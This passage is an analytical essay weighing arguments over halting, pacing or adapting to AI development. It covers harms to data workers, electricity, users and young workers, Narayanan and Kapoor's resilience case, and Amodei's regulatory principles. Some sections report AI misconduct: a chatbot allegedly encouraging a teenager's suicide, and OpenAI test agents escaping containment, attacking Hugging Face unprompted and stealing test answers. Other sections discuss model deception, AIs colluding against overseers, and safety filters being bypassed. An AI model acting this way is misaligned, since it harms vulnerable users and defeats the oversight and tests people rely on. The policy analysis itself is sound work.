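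The complaint about data workers is easier to assess. People label and filter disturbing material so that users never see it. The AI Now Institute cites a January 2023 investigation by *Time* magazine, which found that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. Even badly paid work may be better than a worker's alternatives, but companies could easily afford to pay more. Raising the pay of a thousand full-time workers from $2 to $20 an hour would cost a developer about $36 million a year, a fraction of the cost of developing a leading model. Higher pay would not undo the psychological harm of reading violent material all day, so workers would also need shorter shifts and proper care.

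### Electricity

Bender and colleagues foresaw in 2021 that running a model might eventually use far more energy than training it. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Prompt*, Bender cites 2024 research by Luccioni and colleagues, who estimated that within weeks or months, running ChatGPT had used more energy than training it. They also estimated that generating an answer takes 30 times as much energy as extracting similar text from a source.

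Carlini is more worried about the electricity bills of people who live near data centres. One gigawatt supplies about a million American homes, and New York City uses about ten gigawatts, as much as some companies plan for a single project. According to most reports, power makes up less than 10 percent of a data centre's costs, so its owner can easily offer twice the market rate, and everyone else nearby then has to pay a comparable price. Carlini says that some households' bills have already more than doubled, though he doesn't say how many.

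A defender can answer that a single query uses very little energy. When Bender praised activists in Tucson, Arizona, for blocking a data centre, a fellow panellist told her that people should give up beef and flying to conventions instead. That may be good climate advice, but it doesn't help a family whose electricity bill has doubled. A better reply is that regulators can make data centres pay for the extra supply they need. Efficiency alone may not be enough because, as Carlini points out, companies would pay even more for power if their models became more capable.

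Building language models can also draw resources from other research. Carlini quotes Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which recounts that the Chinese company Baidu took chips from employees working on drug discovery so that it could build a rival to ChatGPT.

### Information, learning and vulnerable users

Anyone can now produce fluent text for which nobody takes responsibility. Bender and colleagues worried that such text would spread prejudice and then end up in the training data of later models. Carlini is more concerned about who controls the models. In 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok answered questions about Israel and the Palestinians by searching for Musk's opinion and repeating it. Its developers said this was unintended and they had fixed it, but the episode still shows how a company could push its owner's views on everyone who uses its model.

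One argument is that people don't learn skills they hand over to a language model. Bender describes a family who use ChatGPT to polish their professional emails, and thinks they are missing the chance to become better writers. The family replies that they check every message before sending it, which addresses accuracy but doesn't give them practice at writing. But an adult who needs to send an email today may reasonably not want a writing lesson. Giulimondi (2024), in *Why academia should cut back on general enthusiasm about CAs*, wants universities to limit their use of language models ("CAs" are conversational agents) because research would otherwise depend on opaque products from a few companies. Open models with well-documented data would address much of that objection. Bender and Giulimondi describe what could happen to learning, but neither measures how much students or workers have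 lost.

The harm to vulnerable users is more serious. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. According to the lawsuit, he told the chatbot that he wanted someone to notice and stop him, and it urged him to hide the signs and offered to help him write a note. Carlini, who finds the evidence damning, adds that families filed seven more lawsuits with similar allegations in November 2025.

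OpenAI responded that its model was safe in almost all such conversations. Even if that is true, many people could still be in danger. If, hypothetically, one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had a dangerous conversation in a given week, that would be 1,200 people. A fuller defence would count the people whom a chatbot has talked out of suicide, but even if chatbots helped more people than they harmed, that would not excuse a failure the company could have prevented.

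### Young workers' jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, studied American payroll records. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employers seem mainly to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

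But AI may not be the main cause. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) blame remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely those AI can help with. Across occupations, the two kinds of exposure have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. When they considered AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and often became statistically indistinguishable from zero.

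The timing gives them some support. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Fortune (2026) reports Federal Reserve research suggesting that remote work could explain up to 64 percent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that their gap persists when they control for remote work and that it kept widening into 2026. They also acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. Lambert and Schindler measured something different, the mix of new hires up to 2025, so their result can't rule out an effect on the number of young people in work in 2026.

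European evidence is just as mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found a 14 percent fall since 2022 in full-time employment of 20-to-24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across all 27 member states. Between 2022 and 2025, hiring rates there fell from 17.9 to 15.9 percent for people aged 15 to 29 and by a slightly larger proportion, from 10.2 to 8.9 percent, for those aged 30 to 49.

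AI has probably kept some young people from getting a first job, but nobody should attribute the whole 19 percent to it. Governments can help beginners find work without first settling how much of it AI caused. If remote work turns out to be the main cause, though, employers could do more by learning to train junior staff remotely than governments could by restricting AI.

### Which harms a halt would address

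Halting the development of new models would do less about present harm than one might expect, because existing models would go on using electricity, talking to troubled teenagers and doing work that companies once gave to beginners. These harms recur with every use, so deployment makes them more pressing, but only withdrawing existing models or adopting better rules would reduce them.

A halt would prevent the harms that come from making more capable models, such as more scraping and more underpaid data work. Fair wages and licences for training text could also prevent much of this harm. But if a developer needs permission from every author, and the training text amounts to a million books, compliance may be so expensive that nobody could train a model at the present scale. Someone who holds this strict view of consent has a reason to oppose the next model whether or not it is dangerous.

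Neither measure would repair the harm already done. The Kenyan workers, the authors and the bereaved families have claims to compensation that don't depend on whether ChatGPT stays in service.

Bender herself has given a reason to prefer rules about conduct. In an interview with Northeastern University, she agreed with the legal scholar Ryan Calo that lasting regulation should address what a technology lets people do, because the techniques keep changing. A ban on large language models would be a rule about a technique. A rule against chatbots that encourage suicide would still apply if developers switched to another technique. Regulation can fail, and someone who expects it to fail may want a halt as a second-best protection. But they would need to show that governments too weak to regulate chatbots could enforce a halt.

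### Whether each use pays for the next model

Bender makes an argument that would link present use to future building. At a science fiction convention, someone who used an image generator for a role-playing game asked her for objections. Those about theft, labour conditions and the environment did not persuade the person, but Bender succeeded when she said that "every use of these systems builds the case for training the next one", and for the next data centre.

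She is right about the direction of the effect, since revenue helps pay for the next training run, but one person who quits makes no noticeable difference. OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion a quarter comes to about $8 a quarter for each weekly user. If 1 percent of users left and they were typical customers, OpenAI would lose about $400 million a year, which is comparable to the cost of developing a leading model. However, most users pay nothing, and each of their requests costs the company money. They contribute to the next model mainly by giving OpenAI evidence of demand to show investors.

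Developers also don't need mass use before they build a model. Google had trained one with 1.57 trillion weights by early 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. Investors who expect a large market later may pay for a model that few people want now. A person who runs an open-weight model at home pays its developer nothing, though the download may still add to a published count.

So the claim justifies organised refusal, but it gives little reason to think that an individual does much harm by asking a chatbot for a recipe. Bender's argument about timing is stronger. She compares AI with plastic, which is now so hard to avoid that living without it takes a lot of time and money, and argues that refusal matters most before a technology becomes that entrenched. Most businesses use AI only in shallow ways, which suggests that there is still time. Opposing the construction of data centres may also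 achieve more than refusing to use chatbots, since the Tucson activists stopped a data centre without first persuading ChatGPT's users to give it up.

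## The case for adapting society instead of restricting models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, share many of Bender's worries about present harm, including worse jobs, surveillance and the concentration of power. But they want governments to regulate how people use AI, prepare society for it, and rarely restrict the building of models. They argue this in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

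Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal technologies. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word doesn't mean unimportant. Electricity and the internet changed how almost everyone lives, but the changes took decades, and people had time to adjust their workplaces and laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly the same of AI, though they present this as the most likely course, not a certainty.

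### Why they expect slow change at work

Some who argue for adapting society separate three kinds of progress. Researchers improve methods, for example by inventing a better kind of language model. Companies build applications with those methods, and people and organisations adopt the applications, which often means changing how they work. Methods can improve in months, but building and adopting applications usually take much longer.

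One reason is safety. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Another reason is that organisations change slowly. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

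Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will suddenly put large numbers of people out of work. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he still expected the big effects to take decades. Both expect more and more human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it.

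The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts very rapid progress, thinks *AI as Normal Technology* looks at the wrong users. The group's 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, points out that doctors didn't wait for hospitals to approve a sepsis tool before using AI. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their institutions.

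Both sides could be right, because a technology can spread quickly and still change employment slowly. A doctor can check a treatment plan with a chatbot without the hospital needing fewer doctors. The reply is stronger when applied to AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research on the day they finish it, without having to satisfy a regulator or rebuild a factory. Slow change in hospitals is therefore little reassurance about recursive self-improvement.

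### Why misuse needs a different argument

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in "Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?" (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that criminals don't need to reorganise a company before they can use a new model. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a normal technology. Thompson accepted their view of jobs but thought the dangers of AI might justify stopping companies from selling some of their products.

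On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. In phishing, for example, a fraudster emails an employee to steal a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a fraudster's request from a marketing department's, so refusing all such requests to stop the fraudster would also make it useless to honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to lie outside the model, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff who know what to look for.

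Defenders can also use AI, and they have the advantage of full access to their own systems. Google has used language models to help find flaws in open-source software before anyone exploits them. If developers train their models to refuse such work, defenders lose the tool, while a determined attacker can train or find another model.

Something like this happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the world's open-weight models. MINT Research (2026) cites the programmer Simon Willison's observation that safety filters stopped Hugging Face's staff from using the leading commercial models to investigate the attack. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run themselves. The restriction clearly hurt the victim, but the incident is a weaker argument for publishing model weights, since the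 companies could have given a verified security team a version with fewer filters.

The balance also varies between fields. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but nobody can do that for human bodies. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can also help defend against biological weapons, by improving the screening for dangerous genetic sequences. They add that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at each of those points.

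### The argument against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation is the attempt to limit who can obtain a dangerous capability. Governments might restrict chip exports, require licences to build or distribute powerful models, or forbid developers from publishing weights. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with controlling nuclear weapons, which has required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even with all that effort, control was feasible only because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

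Advocates of adaptation argue that AI has no equivalent of uranium, a material whose supply can be controlled to limit who builds nuclear weapons. The core techniques are well known, and many organisations have published their code, data and training methods. Advanced chips come closest, but as methods improve, later developers can reach the same capability with fewer of them, and the hardware also gets cheaper.

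Advocates of adaptation also say that rivals, especially states, can match a frontier model within months. (The next section covers the measured delays.) If so, restrictions delay rivals by months at most, and anyone relying on them needs a plan for afterwards. A country that has put all its effort into one chokepoint may not have one. A discovery that makes training much cheaper could then make the restrictions useless at once, leaving hospitals and power grids no better protected than before.

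To prevent that, governments would have to keep extending their control. They might begin by licensing a few large developers. As training became cheaper, they would have to restrict open-weight models, then customers' access to closed ones, and perhaps the publication of research and the movement of researchers between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of nonproliferation to say where they would stop. They also doubt that AI will be the last digital technology to raise this problem, and governments might claim similar powers over the next one.

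Restricting models would mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong, because the law would restrict companies that make useful tools, and their customers, to stop a few criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think estimates of extinction risk are such beliefs, because forecasters have no record of similar events and no precise model to work from, and their figures differ enormously. They note that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and later gave up.

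The liberty argument is serious, but it also supports restricting models. Someone who lives near a chemical plant can object to a danger that the owner imposes on her without her consent, and the earlier discussion of a 10 percent risk relied on the same principle. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the danger from the plant is established and the danger from superintelligence isn't. They may be right, but then the disagreement is about evidence, which the principle of liberty doesn't resolve. The AI Futures Project adds that rules against algorithmic discrimination, a harm Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously, also rest on beliefs that some people reject.

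Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nonproliferation would leave a few companies supplying everyone. If most applications ran on the same model, one flaw in it would expose them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. The AI Futures Project argues that concentration also makes it easier for a government to step in, just as a government trying to cut off money to terrorists quickly would rather deal with a few large banks than thousands of cryptocurrencies.

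A worldwide halt differs from nonproliferation, which lets some people build the most capable models and keeps those models from others. A halt would stop everyone, so rivals would have no new frontier model to match or distill from. The AI Futures Project calls the 2025 essay's picture of nonproliferation a strawman for a related reason. It doesn't want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, and would rather regulate those companies or have the United States and China agree to slow down.

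The argument about cheaper training does apply to a halt. Many more organisations might be able to exceed a limit ten years after 2026, even if only a few giant data centres could exceed it that year, so a long halt would also need steadily tighter enforcement.

### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give three marks by which to recognise an extraordinary intervention:

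1. It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that someone expects and not harm that has occurred.
2. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
3. It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention doesn't need to have all three, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. A restriction is also harder to justify when something less restrictive would work. By these standards, they consider export controls on chips a modest measure. They think voluntary testing before release could even help, because it would give defenders time to prepare. Licences that let the government decide which models a company may release would need a much stronger justification.

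The marks are useful for comparing proposals, but ordinary laws can have the first two. A government that requires a drug company to prove its product safe before selling it is taking a precaution and restricting a company that hasn't harmed anyone. Most people accept this because drugs have killed patients before. A halt would have the first mark and, where misuse is the worry, the second. If a legislature passed it after open debate, it would not have the third. The same halt would be much harder to defend if a president ordered it under emergency powers, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that supporters of a halt should care about the difference.

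### Resilience in practice

They recommend resilience instead, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their best examples come from computer security. The internet let worms spread from machine to machine and do billions of dollars of damage, but governments still let people use it. Software companies made browsers and operating systems safer, tested their programs automatically and got better at distributing patches, which repair known flaws. Many also began paying bounties to outsiders who reported flaws instead of exploiting them.

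Automated bug-finding tools are an even closer comparison. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones crash it. Symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs would send the program down each of its possible paths. For years both have found flaws on a scale no unaided person could match, and anyone, including criminals, could download them. They still became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders fund and use them most.

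Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition wasn't painless. For a while, fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines. A fuzzer also only finds a crash, which a skilled person then has to turn into an attack, while an AI agent built on a language model may be able to do both. A later section covers how well the agents of 2026 do this.

For the next few years, Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted testing and bug bounties for systems that are now poorly defended, such as those of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. In biology, they want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and governments to track dangerous materials. Trusted experts could also try to make dangerous compounds with the help of AI, to find gaps in these safeguards. All of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use language models.

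The limits of resilience depend on how bad a single failure would be. Suppose a hundred groups each attempt one attack, and the defences have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A bank can repay a defrauded customer and fix the weakness, but the same defences are far from good enough against attempts to start a pandemic, where much depends on how quickly doctors can detect and contain an outbreak.

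Adapting society also depends on governments, which Narayanan and Kapoor concede have invested little in resilience. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete action from the US federal government even on measures both sides support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers. Resilience requires passing laws, spending money and coordinating many agencies, and they think decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have left the federal government bad at all three. Restricting a handful of companies is simpler and, as they put it, "morally satisfying".

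This is a weakness in their case. They can't fairly assume that governments would carry out their preferred policy well but enforce a halt badly. Supporters of a halt also need competent governments, but resilience has the advantage that a partial effort still helps. A hospital that repairs its network is safer even if the one in the next town does nothing, whereas a halt that half the world ignores may achieve very little.

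### Using the delay before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposes how to use the months or years of delay that restrictions can provide. She accepts that AI could make it much easier to attack a power grid or engineer a virus, and that some people would try.

Toner argues that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A government can therefore monitor the frontier by watching the few largest computing clusters, but keeping a fixed capability away from terrorists is much harder. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a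 little uranium.

She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest models into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. She supports some restrictions to lengthen the buffer, including delaying the publication of weights for equally capable models. Better forecasts of dangerous capabilities would also lengthen it by letting preparation begin earlier.

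The length of the buffer depends on what "available" means. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip at home only a couple of years later. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a few months refers to public access of any kind, and an open model may still need expensive machines. For some capabilities the buffer may be shorter still. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats, and Toner took this as a sign that the time for preparation had begun. That August, OpenAI published an open-weight model that nearly equalled its best closed one on a test of practical biological knowledge. The buffer on that measure was close to zero, although a high test score does not prove that a model can help someone make a weapon.

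Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued for work of this kind in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. This differs from trying to influence which capabilities exist or how far they spread. They argue that such attempts block beneficial uses and become less feasible as more developers enter the field, but they still call adaptation a complement to them, not a replacement.

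The case for adaptation is compatible with slower development. Toner says she wouldn't like humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Slowing development would spread those threats out, and a halt would give defenders time to deal with existing threats before anyone created more. She argues against permanent restrictions on who may have a capability, and says her argument doesn't apply to policies aimed at the frontier or to the risk of an AI takeover.

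### A system that acts against its operators

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their approach to AI takeover. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

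The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and that being unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist. It compares this attitude to that of people in early March 2020 who thought a global pandemic was too uncertain to prepare for. The asteroid example also seems to favour preparation. If astronomers had needed ten years to finish their measurements, a 2 percent chance of impact would have been a good reason to start working on a way to deflect the asteroid.

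Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger speculative, but they also have better reasons for their optimism. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would not be given more important tasks. They acknowledge that a system might behave well only until it has enough power to stop pretending, and that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to watch for deception, and give each system access only to what its task requires.

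This dispute rests on a disagreement about whether people can keep AI from gaining power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to gain power whatever people do, so they think everything depends on its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor are pessimistic about guaranteeing its aims but optimistic about denying it power. They doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI, except in a few areas such as chess.

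If they are right about that, resilience does help against misaligned systems. An AI trying to make a pathogen would need DNA, and a supplier that screens its orders can catch a dangerous one whether it comes from a terrorist or an AI. A well-patched hospital network is harder for either to break into. Many separate obstacles could be enough to stop an AI of roughly human ability, particularly if failed attempts alerted people.

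The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable in the early stages, but expects AI to outgrow them. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into the Israeli intelligence service Mossad and everyone else. A good password protects you from everyone else, but no password will help if Mossad wants your data. Intelligence agencies protect themselves against such opponents partly by checking that their staff are loyal, and the equivalent for an AI is checking its aims.

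Narayanan and Kapoor would use AI systems to guard against other AI systems, but the AI Futures Project answers that this fails if both are misaligned. In one of its scenarios, the United States and China each rely on an AI for protection against the other, and the two AIs make a deal with each other. The Project accepts that a defence might work if some of the systems were trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about shared flaws suggests that having many developers might make that more likely, but developers who use similar training methods could easily produce systems with similar flaws.

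The break-in at Hugging Face is the closest thing to a test so far. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) classes it as a failure that people should expect of complicated systems. A good deal supports that reading. According to MINT Research, the agents' supposedly isolated environment could still reach the internet through the system it used to install software, and the security expert Dan Guido called the episode a failure of containment. Engineers know how to close such a gap, and Hugging Face survived the break-in.

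OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They communicated through message boards, got out, and took the answers to a test from the company's database. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI only later revealed that its agents were responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies heavily on monitoring by the operator, which did not prevent this attack. Society could absorb the failure because the agents did limited damage, but much more capable agents might do more damage than society can absorb.

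Resilience is therefore a good answer to many separate misuses but only a partial one to misaligned AI. It becomes less useful as the gap in ability between the system and its opponents grows, and it depends on recovery, which is possible only if people survive. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of the measures they favour, such as encouraging open releases, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. They recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

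In September 2026 Narayanan commented on a chart in which Anthropic rated how much of its own research AI had automated, with the highest level still at zero. He expects people to remain necessary for the work between well-defined tasks, and thinks this bottleneck helps keep them in control. He thinks "full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement in a closed loop without people, could remove the bottleneck. He considers that process a better target for regulation than a limit on computing power or a definition of superintelligence.

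A rule against such a loop would restrict how companies may build models, even though the loop had not yet harmed anyone. The 2026 essay treats precautions of this kind with suspicion, though this one would be narrow. The rule would also need to specify how much human involvement is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that a person who must approve every decision an AI makes can become a rubber stamp. If the rule were badly written, a company could comply by employing someone who approves everything without real review.

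## The developers' case for building carefully because others will build anyway

Dario Amodei also wants the law to limit recursive self-improvement. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects AI to become extremely powerful soon, and his company, Anthropic, is helping to build it. He thinks that if Anthropic stopped, others would carry on, and some of them would be less careful.

### Amodei's two essays

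Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very much, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models in 2026 misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. If slowing down gave researchers even another year or two before models reached critical capabilities, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk. He says he changed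 his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

He wants companies to pace development without halting it. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access similar to that of employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from their governments. Those governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

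In November Amodei set out the reasoning behind Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks AI's risks depend on who builds it, how carefully they train and test it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A well-built system could also help defend against a badly built one. People used to ask him whether the benefits were worth the risks, as if the odds were fixed. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they couldn't.

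Only the worry about authoritarian states depends on what others would do, so the other two reasons would count even against a halt that every country joined. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties took part, and suspects that he would not. If Amodei would favour it, he and the supporters of a halt disagree mainly about whether governments could arrange one; if he wouldn't, they disagree about the danger itself. On the danger, thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain his assertion that AI can be built safely. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had acknowledged that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

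Amodei also speaks for a company that sells the models. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and raised $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei largely shares that doubt, which is why he wants laws. His financial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to be wary of claims that outsiders can't check, such as his promise that Anthropic would recognise when it had to stop.

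### The five principles and the waiting period

Amodei asks legislators to adopt five principles for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

1. Companies must assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
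2. Government agencies or licensed third parties must test and audit the models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators get employee-like access, so that they can check what a company actually does.
4. A company must wait about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator can extend the wait.
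5. Safety standards rise with capability, and the authorities can block a model that reaches a given level of capability without meeting the standard for it.

The waiting period is meant to keep people involved in recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each generation must wait *w* days before it helps to build the next, a company can build at most 365/*w* generations a year, however fast its AI works. A 60-day wait allows about six generations, and a 90-day wait allows about four. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models, which would allow 26.

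So the rule does little while a generation takes half a year to build, since researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. It would matter a lot if AI could build a successor in a week. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI objects that the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. He has a point, because a company that produces two generations a year could double its pace before it reached even the 90-day limit. The rule also wouldn't stop the company from making each generation a bigger jump.

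### The replaceability argument

Anthropic has put its main premise more bluntly than Amodei does in these essays. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, the company calls its strategy a bet: "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. If we don't build the next model, someone else will build a similar one at almost the same time.
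2. So our refusal would hardly delay it.
3. We are more careful than whoever would replace us, and our example makes others more careful.
4. So we reduce the risk by building.

The claim that refusing changes little because someone else would build the same thing is the replaceability argument. At most, it shows that building does no extra harm, and a company could accept that and go into medical imaging instead. The reason to build comes from the further claim that a careful developer would be a good influence. Anthropic's case therefore requires it to be easy to replace as a builder but hard to replace as a good influence. A company can be both, but success makes this harder, because a developer that pulls the whole field forward is no longer easy to replace. Amodei acknowledges the tension, saying that a leading company influences others more strongly but that being ahead also speeds up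 the field.

The argument also requires that care make a real difference to the outcome. If a careless developer's superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and a careful developer's has a 5 percent chance, it matters a great deal who builds it. If the chances are 95 and 90 percent, as Yudkowsky and Soares might say, replacing the careless developer with the careful one achieves very little, and it makes more sense to prevent both from building it.

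The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a general form of the idea that "someone will build it." He suggests that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is plausible, but it doesn't specify when a capability will arrive, and it would hold whether that happened in 2028 or 2078. It doesn't specify the order in which capabilities arrive either, and Bostrom himself has argued that people should try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Someone can therefore accept the whole conjecture and still want a halt so that alignment research can catch up.

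OpenAI has a different argument for continuing to build. In "Planning for AGI and beyond" (2023), it proposed releasing a series of steadily more capable systems, so that people and institutions could adapt and the company could learn from its mistakes while they were still small. OpenAI feared that chips would accumulate during a long wait, and that the first developer to use them all would make a sudden jump in capability. This would be a reason for gradual release even if OpenAI had no competitors. Supporters of a temporary halt therefore need to say what would happen to the unused chips. In OpenAI's "People must remain in control of the future" (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman add that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

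### Whether it matters that someone else would do it

Philosophers discussed this excuse long before anyone built a language model. Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and work harder. Someone who looks only at consequences will tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice overlooked George's special responsibility for what he himself does.

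George's situation is a lot like the one Anthropic describes. The big difference is that George can take the job and work slowly, while a company that wants to influence the field by leading it has to work as hard as its rivals to stay ahead.

Jonathan Glover takes up this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He imagines a hundred bandits who come upon a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, he has obviously harmed that villager. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers still lose all their lunches, but each bandit can say that he harmed nobody, because no villager would notice the loss of one bean. Glover answers that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole. Each bandit has caused a hundredth of the loss of a hundred lunches, or one lunch.

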